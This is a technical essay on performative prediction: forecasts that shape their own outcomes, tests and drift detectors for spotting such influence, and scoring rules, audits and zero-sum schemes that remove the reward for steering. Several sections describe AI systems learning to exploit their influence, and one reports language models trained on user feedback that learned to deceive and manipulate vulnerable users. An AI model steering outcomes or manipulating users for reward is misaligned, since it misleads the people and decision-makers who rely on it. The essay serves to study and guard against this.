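A mistaken forecast of low risk is easier to catch than a self-fulfilling forecast of high risk. Zezulka and Genin give the example of a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk because hospitals had always sent them straight to intensive care. If doctors had used the model to send such patients home, the resulting deaths would have revealed the error. A self-fulfilling forecast produces no such evidence. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes one in which a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because of the prediction, and the patient dies.

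Randomising forecasts reveals influence that the audit misses. If the job centre gave forecasts of 0.5 and 0.8 at random to similar people, it would need only about 36 in each group to detect the difference in outcomes. It could more sensibly randomise the training itself, since officials need to know how each person would do with and without it. Zezulka and Genin argue that predictions for such decisions should estimate both of these outcomes.

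### Testing for the incentive

The developer can't tell the cause of a calibration gap from the gap alone, since an overconfident model and one that exploits its influence can both report 0.75. To distinguish them, she can ask about similar towns and tell the model either that she will publish its answer or that she will seal it until after the vote. An accurate model reports 0.643 for the published answer and 0.6 for the sealed one. A model that exploits its influence reports 0.75 and 0.6, and an overconfident one is too high on both. The accurate model changes its answer too, so she can't interpret a change until she has measured b. A model that never learned to take publication into account will give the same answer in both cases, whatever its training rewarded.

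Researchers can also test the training method instead of the finished model. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) contains the first published tests of this kind. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learner causes in the data it later receives. The paper calls an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve the score, and *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would adopt that behaviour more often than chance. A learner may still not pursue a revealed incentive because its training was too short, as could happen with a ballot forecaster that gains only 0.0046 per town. The tests are therefore extremely simple, so that a learner that can find the incentive will do so.

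In the supervised-learning test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero on the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the current step, but removes the first number's whole variance from the error on the next step.

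The reinforcement-learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round than cooperating, but lowers the next round's reward by one point. Constant cooperation therefore earns 0 per round and constant defection earns −½. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so only the current round's reward counts and the learner should defect. If it cooperates, it has responded to the effect of its moves on later rewards.

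Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent or an ordinary policy gradient passed the tests almost every time. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and at regular intervals replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. The loss and reward stayed the same, but the learners often failed both tests, and failed more often with larger populations and shorter intervals. Population-based training selects among whole models, the same kind of selection that favoured the ballot forecaster publishing 0.70.

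Failures occurred even when selection followed every step, too soon for a learner to collect a later reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest this also happens because a learner cooperating now was probably cooperating a step ago, so cooperation coincides with good scores when selection occurs. They tested this without selection, using *Q-learning*, a method that keeps a running average of the reward after each action, with a discount factor of zero. The learner repeats its last action most of the time, so its average for cooperating comes mostly from rounds that followed cooperation, and its average for defecting comes mostly from rounds that followed defection. In 10 of 30 runs, it kept cooperating most of the time. In one set of examples, the failing runs cooperated in 80 to 90 percent of rounds, and extending runs to 50,000 steps didn't fix the problem.

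But these failures occurred only when the researchers gave each learner a made-up memory of a bad result from defecting and a cooperative first state. Without that start, the learners always learned to defect. So the result shows that a zero discount factor doesn't always prevent the problem, but it gives little evidence of how often the problem would occur by accident.

The proposed remedy was *context swapping*, which moves each learner through several copies of the environment in turn, so that any benefit from its influence goes to the next learner to arrive. This brought cooperation close to its normal level, except that groups of ten learners with selection at every step still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. With Q-learning, every run passed.

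Context swapping didn't work in a more realistic simulation, in which a small neural network recommended articles on an imaginary news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Readers became more interested in any topic the site put at the top, and types of reader who liked the top article visited more often. Over 20 runs, population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed readers' interests more and the mix of readers faster. The readership typically shrank to one type within a few hundred steps. At equal accuracy, population-based training produced more change than training without selection when accuracy was above 60 percent, and less when it was below. Context swapping mostly slowed down the learners trained without selection and left the drift under selection about the same, perhaps because the copies of the site had grown so different that a recommender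 suited to one was unsuited to the next.

Readers in the simulation were programmed to respond to articles, so the results are evidence about training methods and not about real news sites. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) lists three ways a predictor could come to exploit its influence even when no gradient runs through the outcome. It could be developed by something other than gradient updates, a process that population-based training partly represents. It could search among possible predictions for the one with the best expected score. Or it could train only on history and then generalise badly when it has information that its predictions affect the outcome. Krueger and colleagues' tests can't detect this last failure, because their learners are trained and tested in the same environment.

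### Detecting influence from drift

A company with a model already running might look for changes in its data instead. Fybish and Susnjak separate changes that the model causes from outside changes, such as an ageing population in a hospital's records. Standard drift detectors raise an alarm for both.

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a detector called CheckerBoard, which tries to tell whether a change in the data comes from the model's classifications or from an outside trend. It replaces the classifications with an arbitrary pattern. For a while, cases with a low value of some feature receive label 0 and cases with a high value receive label 1, and then the labels swap. If whichever type of loan applicant the lender is approving becomes more common after every swap, the classifications are probably the cause, because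 a steady outside trend wouldn't follow the swaps.

On simulated streams of 100,000 cases, longer periods between swaps made detection more reliable, unless sudden outside changes came more often than the swaps. In a setting where classifications made a type of case rarer, the detector found the influence in half of the runs at a low strength and in all of them at ten times that strength. It raised false alarms in 0 to 20 percent of runs without influence. The paper describes this rate as low, but the significance level was set at 1 percent, so a company should probably confirm an alarm before acting on it.

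They also tried two ordinary detectors, ADWIN, which monitors the data, and DDM, which monitors for rising error. When they paired ADWIN with a classifier that caused the drift, ADWIN did better than CheckerBoard except at the lowest strength. DDM never detected the drift, since a self-fulfilling prediction can make the error fall.

Every drift detector misses influence once training has settled. If the ballot forecaster has published 0.643 for years, the pass rate stays at 64.3 percent and nothing drifts, though b is still 0.3. Gower-Winter and colleagues found this in their own tests, where CheckerBoard had to detect the influence before the deployed classifier brought the data to a stable state. CheckerBoard also requires the company to misclassify some people on purpose, and it failed on credit card fraud, where only 0.172 percent of cases were positive. The researchers found no real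 dataset with known influence to test on, so they added simulated influence to three existing ones.

### Changing the data and learning from them

A predictor that reacts to its own effects also makes its evidence somewhat less reliable. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines how well a model does on a whole population when it trained on a sample that reacted to it. Its example is a routing app that a company tests on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area.

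They bound how far the model's loss can exceed the lowest possible loss. Part of the bound is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. Another part depends on the share of the sample that changed in response to predictions, and shrinks only if that share does. Each round of retraining can add to it. The additions stay limited if ε(1 + β/γ) is below 1, which is Brown and colleagues' condition for retraining to converge, and grow exponentially if it is above 1. In the worst case, the model's predictions cause outcomes that match them in the sample but contradict them in the wider population.

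The paper illustrates the bound with German employment records, which didn't include real predictions. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had a change in at least one recorded feature within 14 days. With 95 percent confidence, the loss on the population then exceeds the training loss by at most 0.3. Sampling error accounts for only 0.01 of that, and the 3 percent of people whose features changed account for the other 0.29. The loss is the logarithmic score, and always predicting 50 percent scores 0.69, so a guarantee of 0.3 is weak.

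They conclude that the more a model changes the world, the less it can learn from it, though strictly it is the upper limit on the error that grows, and the error itself may not. They advise keeping the first model, which was trained on data unaffected by its predictions, and using the sample's reactions to estimate how the population will react. In the German records, for example, their formula estimates that at most about 3.1 percent of the population would react. For the ballot measure, this advice would mean publishing 0.6, although retraining would reach the accurate 0.643. Keeping the first model is safer only if the other towns might react differently from those in the sample.

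### Language models trained on outcomes

The closest experiments with language models concern users' reactions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get approval. When only 2 percent of users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. An average over all users would hide most of the problem, much as pooling hid the ballot forecaster's errors. The result is what we would expect from the theory, because the output affects a reaction that arrives within the scored window. However, the users were simulated and the models weren't forecasting anything.

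Developers do train forecasting models on real outcomes. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used a 14-billion-parameter model that gives one probability per episode and, like the ballot forecaster, receives minus the squared error as its reward. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the improvement in Brier score from such training at 5 to 10 percent. But a model trained on questions that have already resolved can't affect their answers. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) used past Polymarket questions and limited the model to information available at the time. *AlphaBet* (2026) also uses resolved questions, and adds up the scores of an agent's forecasts on successive dates. If a developer used that objective on live questions and published the forecasts, training would reward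 early forecasts that made later ones easier.

*FutureWorld* (2026) is closer to a live test because its agents forecast events that haven't happened yet and train on the outcomes as they arrive. The paper reports eight consecutive days of training, with each day's model scored on the same 500 questions. The forecasts could affect the outcomes only if somebody saw them and acted on them. Also, 500 questions spread across all probabilities would leave too few at any one forecast to detect a gap of 0.075.

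Even if readers did respond, a common way of training these models might not reward steering. *FutureWorld* uses group relative policy optimisation, which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. All the answers in a group are scored against the same outcome. Suppose a model in the ballot example gives 0.65 and 0.75 for the same town, and the developer publishes one of them at random. The measure passes 66 percent of the time on average, so the expected loss is 0.2245 for 0.65 and 0.2325 for 0.75, and training favours 0.65. When each report had its own town, 0.75 had the lower loss. These figures are an original calculation. The same effect occurs when rival models are scored on the same towns, because one published forecast has moved the vote for all of them.

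Many versions of GRPO also divide by the spread of scores in the group, which changes the result. With two answers, every comparison counts the same, however close the scores. If an event has a 64.3 percent chance, a forecast of 0.75 beats 0.643 whenever the event happens, which is 64.3 percent of the time, so training keeps pushing the forecast upward. Ranking pairs of forecasts by which was closer to the outcome, as in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, has the same bias. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* warns that long training on outcomes can lead to forecasts near 0 or 100 percent, which it takes as a likely sign that the model isn't really searching and reasoning. Whatever the cause, those forecasts come from questions the model couldn't influence. An auditor who found them in a published forecaster could easily mistake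 them for steering, so the sealed questions are worth the extra work.

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a language model on the accuracy of forecasts that could change the outcome, even in simulation. The nearest evidence is the toy predictor of 2020 and the simulated users of 2024. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) notes that nobody has yet tested whether the skill of one model trained on tens of thousands of news questions carries over to trading with real money. Trading would also be a natural place to look for influence, because a large enough trade moves the price.

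## Choosing scores and questions that reward the calibrated report

If tests show that a forecaster exploits its influence on outcomes, the developer can switch to training that treats outcomes as data. If she needs a reward-based gradient for other reasons, she can instead change the reward by choosing a different score or asking a different question.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no proper score always favours the calibrated report, so swapping one for another doesn't solve the problem. But the size of the error depends on the score.

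### How inaccurate the best-scoring report can be

Let D(p) be the forecaster's score if the event happens minus her score if it doesn't, after a report of p. Under squared error this is p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1. Raising the report slightly raises the chance of the event at the rate b, which is worth b × D(p) to her. It also moves the report further from the true chance, which costs her (p − q) times D′(p), the rate at which D rises. At the best-scoring report the two balance, unless that report is 0 or 1:

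p − q(p) = b × D(p)/D′(p).

So a calibrated report can score best only if b or D(p) is zero there, and a smooth curve drawn at random has probability zero of meeting either condition. This explains the earlier theorem about random responses, which Oesterheld and colleagues prove for any number of outcomes. They assume that the height and slope of the curve vary randomly at each point without concentrating on particular values. The theorem doesn't give the size of the error, which could be tiny.

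Their bound deals with the size. It uses the Euclidean distance between the reported probabilities of all the outcomes and the true ones. For squared error, the distance is at most

L × distance from the report to the uniform forecast,

where L is the steepest slope of the response. In the ballot example L is 0.3, and the best-scoring report gives probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 to passing and failing. That is 0.354 from the uniform forecast of one half each, so the bound is 0.106. The true probabilities are 0.675 and 0.325, so the report is off by 0.075 on each outcome, and the distance is √(0.075² + 0.075²) = 0.106. The bound is exact because, with two outcomes and a straight-line response, it is the balance equation in another form.

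A reader who knew the slope could correct the error by subtracting 0.3 × (0.75 − 0.5) from the published 0.75, which gives 0.675.

Before seeing the report, she can say only that a slope of 0.3 allows a calibration gap of up to 0.15. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated straight-line responses and found that the largest error matched this kind of bound for slopes up to 0.5. For steeper slopes the largest error shrinks, because nearly any forecast then pulls the outcome close to itself.

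### Bending the score

Since the gap is b × D(p)/D′(p), a developer can shrink it by choosing a score for which D′(p) is large relative to D(p). An exponential D can do this at every p. Suppose the forecaster earns e^(Kp) × (1/K + 1 − p) if the measure passes and e^(Kp) × (1/K − p) if it fails. This score is strictly proper, D(p) is e^(Kp), and the gap is b/K.

| Score | Largest possible gap at a slope of 0.3 | Best-scoring ballot report | Gap for the ballot | Cost of a small misreport at 0.7 relative to 0.3 |
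|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.150 | 0.750 | 0.075 | 1 |
| Logarithmic | 0.067 | 0.726 | 0.058 | about 1 |
| Exponential, K = 10 | 0.030 | 0.686 | 0.030 | 55 |
| Exponential, K = 30 | 0.010 | 0.657 | 0.010 | 163,000 |

The logarithmic score does better than squared error here, and it never rewards a claim of certainty. At a slope of 0.4, the best report is 1 under squared error and about 0.82 under the logarithmic score.

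The last column shows a drawback of the exponential scores. With K = 30, nearly all of the reward comes from questions with high probabilities, so a model could be careless about the rest. Oesterheld and colleagues remark that a human expert would get millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one half. They also prove that any proper score that guarantees a small gap must have stakes that vary this much, and that the variation grows exponentially as the guaranteed gap shrinks.

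In principle, the exponential score still works under a reward-based gradient, because it assumes that the forecaster counts all of her influence on the outcome. In practice, the huge range of rewards would make training very noisy. The score also gives the forecaster a preference for the event to happen. In the bank run example with K = 10, the best report is about 0.975, which makes a run 94 percent likely. If the developer reverses the score so that low reports carry the high stakes, the best report is about 0.06 and the chance of a run is about 9 percent. The developer's choice between the two versions therefore determines whether a run is likely, and she may not notice that it does.

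### More than two outcomes

With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the gap as small as the developer likes. Suppose three candidates have chances of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Whenever a forecast gives the two trailing candidates different chances, some of their supporters move to the leader, whose chance rises by 0.15 times the difference. Under squared error, the forecaster's best report is 0.619, 0.255 and 0.126. The leader's chance is then 0.619, as reported, but the other two each have a chance of 0.190. She reports a false difference between them because it raises the leader's chance, which makes the race easier to predict.

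To stop this, a score would have to penalize false differences heavily relative to what she gains from a stronger leader. An honest forecaster's expected score forms a bowl over a triangle whose corners are the three certain outcomes. If she misreports along one of the bowl's contour lines, the penalty depends on how sharply the line bends. A contour that surrounds a circle in the middle of the triangle can't bend sharply everywhere, so somewhere she can misreport with little penalty, and some response rewards her for it. With two outcomes, the triangle shrinks to a line, so she has no contour line to misreport along.

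The proof gives a floor of only about 0.004 in Euclidean distance when L is 0.3, so it doesn't rule out a very good score for three outcomes. Squared error guarantees only that the distance is at most 0.245. Nobody has shown where between the two the best possible guarantee lies.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated squared error with five outcomes and randomly chosen linear responses. They dropped 52 of 1,000 runs that took longer than two minutes. In the rest, the best-scoring report was 0.100 from the true probabilities on average, and more than 0.138 away in a quarter of runs. This distance depended more on how far the calibrated report was from uniform than on the strength of the influence. But the simulated responses were strong. The line fitted to the results implies an average L of about 0.56, and at an L of 0.3 it predicts a distance of about 0.04.

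### Adding an audit

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds a penalty for lying. The forecaster faces an audit, and the further her report is from the true probability, the more likely she is to fail. As in Tsoy and colleagues' model, an accurate forecast doesn't change the outcome's probability, so the ballot's true probability is 0.643.

Suppose the chance of failing is the square of the misreport, so a report of 0.75 fails about 1.1 percent of audits. With squared error as the score, the best report is then

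0.643 + 0.0857/(0.8 + 2c),

where c is the fine. With no fine this is 0.75, with a fine of 1 it is 0.673, and with a fine of 10 it is 0.647. It never reaches 0.643. Near the truth, a small misreport hardly changes the chance of failing, while the gain from influence is still in full force. Chan proves that no fine is large enough for any strictly proper score, unless the true probability is 0, one half or 1.

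The remedy is to stop rewarding accuracy. If the forecaster gets a fixed payment whatever happens, its report affects its earnings only through the audit, so even a small fine for a dishonest report makes the honest one best. An employer can do this with a salary and the threat of an investigation.

Auditing also works under a reward-based gradient, but only if the developer already knows the true probability. Chan acknowledges this requirement and doubts that the idea extends to algorithms. The developer must also audit against the probability that holds once the forecast is published. If the auditor instead uses 0.6, the chance of the event with no forecast, the forecaster will publish 0.6 and be wrong by three percentage points.

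### Scoring only the gap

The developer could estimate the gap from the votes instead. The average squared error is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), and only the second term, which measures how unpredictable the vote is, rewards steering. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proposes subtracting an unbiased estimate of that term from the score.

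The simplest case needs only two similar towns that see the same forecast. Their formula then reduces to multiplying the two errors:

loss = (y₁ − p)(y₂ − p),

where each y is 1 if that town passes the measure and 0 if it doesn't. If the towns vote independently, the average loss is (q − p)². That is 0.0056 for a published 0.75 and zero for 0.643. A reward-based gradient therefore leads to 0.643 even though the vote falls inside the training episode, and the developer doesn't need to know a or b.

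This method assumes that the towns vote independently. If a regional swing makes them vote alike, unpredictability affects the score again. With a correlation of 0.2 the best report is 0.661, and if the towns always vote the same way it returns to 0.75. The score is also noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.23 for a single pair of towns at 0.643, though this falls to 0.003 when 100 towns share each forecast. Boeken and colleagues note that noise doesn't change which report is best, but it would slow down training. The method also needs a second copy of the event, which some events, such as a run on a particular bank, don't have.

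When there are several calibrated reports, they all do equally well under this score. In the bank run example, small steps under this score lead to 0.6 from any report between 0.3 and about 0.77. A model that starts at 0.55 ends at 0.1 if it learns from outcomes as data, at 0.6 if it learns from the gap, and at 1 if it learns from ordinary squared error.

### Asking a conditional question

Boeken and colleagues mainly propose changing the question. If people's reactions affect an outcome only through some variable that the forecaster can name, a forecast for each value of that variable can be correct no matter who reads it. For example, suppose the health office that steps in when it expects an outbreak can now cut the chance only from 0.8 to 0.4. The forecaster gives two numbers, 0.8 if the office does nothing and 0.4 if it acts. Publishing them affects what the office does but doesn't make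 either number wrong.

The variable must *separate* the forecast from the outcome: it must carry all of the forecast's influence on the outcome, and nothing else may distort its link with the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that without this condition, a developer who knows only which variables affect which others cannot be sure that a correct forecast exists. In the health office example, the condition would fail if residents also read the forecast and stayed at home.

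A correct forecast now exists, but an ordinary score still doesn't reward it. Suppose the office acts if the forecast says that acting helps. An honest forecaster reports a 0.8 chance of an outbreak if the office does nothing and 0.4 if it acts. The office acts, and her average squared error is 0.24. If she reports 0.8 and 0.9 instead, the office does nothing, which doubles the chance of an outbreak to 0.8 but lowers her average squared error to 0.16. Because the office never acts, nobody finds out that the 0.9 was false. Othman and Sandholm described this problem in 2010. Boeken and colleagues extend it by showing that if the condition can depend on the forecast in any way, an ordinary score can fail to reward a correct forecast even for the condition that occurs.

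The ballot has the same weakness. Bengio and colleagues' predictor also answers a conditional question, and their scaffold publishes the number p at which the predictor's answer equals p. If the developer used a reward-based gradient to train this predictor on the published number's score, it could answer 0.525 + 0.3p instead of the true 0.45 + 0.3p. The scaffold would then publish 0.75, the report with the best score. Their separate rule against training on consequences prevents this, but the conditional question alone doesn't.

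Boeken and colleagues compare several repairs to the score:

- **Score only the gap, condition by condition.** The lie about the health office then gains nothing, but it costs nothing either unless the office sometimes acts anyway. The estimate needs at least two outcomes for each condition.
- **Weight by rarity.** If the office acts at random some of the time, the developer can divide each loss by the probability of the action taken. The expected total is then the sum of the losses for both actions, whatever the office tends to do: 0.40 for the honest forecast and 0.65 for the lie. The office has to know its own probabilities and accept that it will sometimes choose badly on purpose.
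- **Pay for results.** The forecaster earns 1 if there is no outbreak and 0 if there is, so she gets 0.6 on average if the office acts and 0.2 if it doesn't. This makes her want the office to act, but any forecast that leads it to act pays the same. Adding 0.3 times a proper score between 0 and 1 makes 0.4 the best report for that action. The extra score has to be smaller than the difference of 0.4, so that it can't make the wrong action pay better.

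All three still work under a reward-based gradient in the health office example. The third works by rewarding the model for steering the outcome in a chosen direction, so the developer has to specify what the office wants, including how much weight it gives the cost of intervening.

### Setting forecasters against each other

*Joint Scoring Rules* gives a way to remove the gain from steering without anyone having to state their preferences. Two forecasters answer the same conditional question, and each earns her score minus the other's. If the outcome becomes easier to predict, both scores rise by the same amount, so the difference doesn't change.

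In the health office example, the office judges each action by the more favourable of the two forecasts for it. If one forecaster says 0.9 for acting while her rival honestly says 0.4, the office acts, and the liar finishes 0.25 behind. If both say 0.9, the office does nothing and they tie, but this shared lie isn't stable because either could switch to 0.4, prompt the office to act and finish 0.25 ahead. The paper proves that, in every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the action it prefers and both forecasters are honest about that action. It also shows that, among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. It concludes that such incentives are very unlikely to arise by accident.

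The same idea works for the ballot. One forecaster publishes a number p, and a rival sees it and privately predicts the vote. A good rival predicts q exactly, so the publisher's relative loss is (p − q)², which is smallest at p = 0.643. The rival replaces the second town from the previous method, so one vote is enough.

The rival has to know about as much as the publisher. If she always says 0.5, her loss is always 0.25, and subtracting that constant from the publisher's loss doesn't change which report is best, so the publisher goes back to 0.75. If she always says 0.6, the publisher's best report is 0.675. The theorems assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, and the paper leaves private information to future work.

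Its experiments used a simulated decision-maker with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. The training gradient ran through the effect of the forecasts on the decision, so training directly rewarded the models for manipulating it. With an ordinary score, forecasts for the chosen actions became very accurate, but average accuracy over all the actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Errors reinforced themselves, because the worse a model's forecast for an action was, the more its score improved when it kept that action from being chosen. With zero-sum scores, both kinds of accuracy rose together and the decision-maker did better.

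A second experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Training them against a slightly different version of themselves, made by randomly switching off parts of the network, reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the influence from the gradient. Training them against an identical copy did no better than removing the influence.

The zero-sum score works even under a more direct incentive than a reward-based gradient, at least in a small simulation. A forecast can still have some influence if the conditions are too coarse. For example, "the office acts" might mean closing schools or offering vaccines, and the forecast could affect which one the office chooses. The paper suggests repeatedly splitting the options in half, so that even a very long list takes few comparisons.

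Ordinary competition offers a weaker form of the same protection. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a prediction market's equilibrium forecast is close to a calibrated report if each trader has little weight in the market.

| Method | What it needs | What it gives up | Ballot report with a reward-based gradient, vote inside the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential score | A yes-or-no event and a limit on the slope | Equal care over all probabilities | 0.657 with K = 30 |
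| Squared error plus an audit | The true probability | An exactly calibrated report | 0.647 with a fine of 10 |
| Fixed payment plus an audit | The true probability | Any reward for learning from outcomes | 0.643 |
| Score for the gap alone | Independent outcomes under one forecast | One-off events | 0.643 |
| Conditional question, ordinary score | A variable that separates report and outcome | A single overall forecast | 0.750, using a false curve |
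| Zero-sum score | A rival that knows as much | Simplicity, and a strict incentive about untaken options | 0.643 |

Scoring the forecaster only on outcomes that its report could not influence also removes the incentive, but the forecaster then ignores its own effect and publishes 0.6.

### Accurate forecasts of bad outcomes

A calibrated report can still cause harm, as it did at the job centre and in the bank run. The lying forecaster in the health office example would also pass a calibration audit, because she gave a 0.8 chance of an outbreak if the office did nothing, the office did nothing, and outbreaks followed 80 percent of the time.

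Ordinary proper scores have a drawback when several reports are calibrated. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a forecaster never scores best with a calibrated report that lies between the others, which rules out 0.6 in the bank run. Scoring only the gap, or using a zero-sum score for a published number, removes this preference against middle reports, but then the outcome depends on where training started.

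Oesterheld and colleagues suggest relying on a calibrated forecaster only for questions that have exactly one calibrated answer, and a desirable one. That rules out the bank run, and it requires someone to know the response fairly well beforehand. Otherwise, the conditional question seems better when someone can use the answer. If the forecaster is honest about both actions, the health office can compare 0.8 with 0.4 and decide according to its own priorities. A conditional forecast helps depositors less. A newspaper could truthfully tell them that the bank will probably survive if few people withdraw their money and probably fail if many do, but each depositor wants to know what the others will do, which the forecast leaves out.
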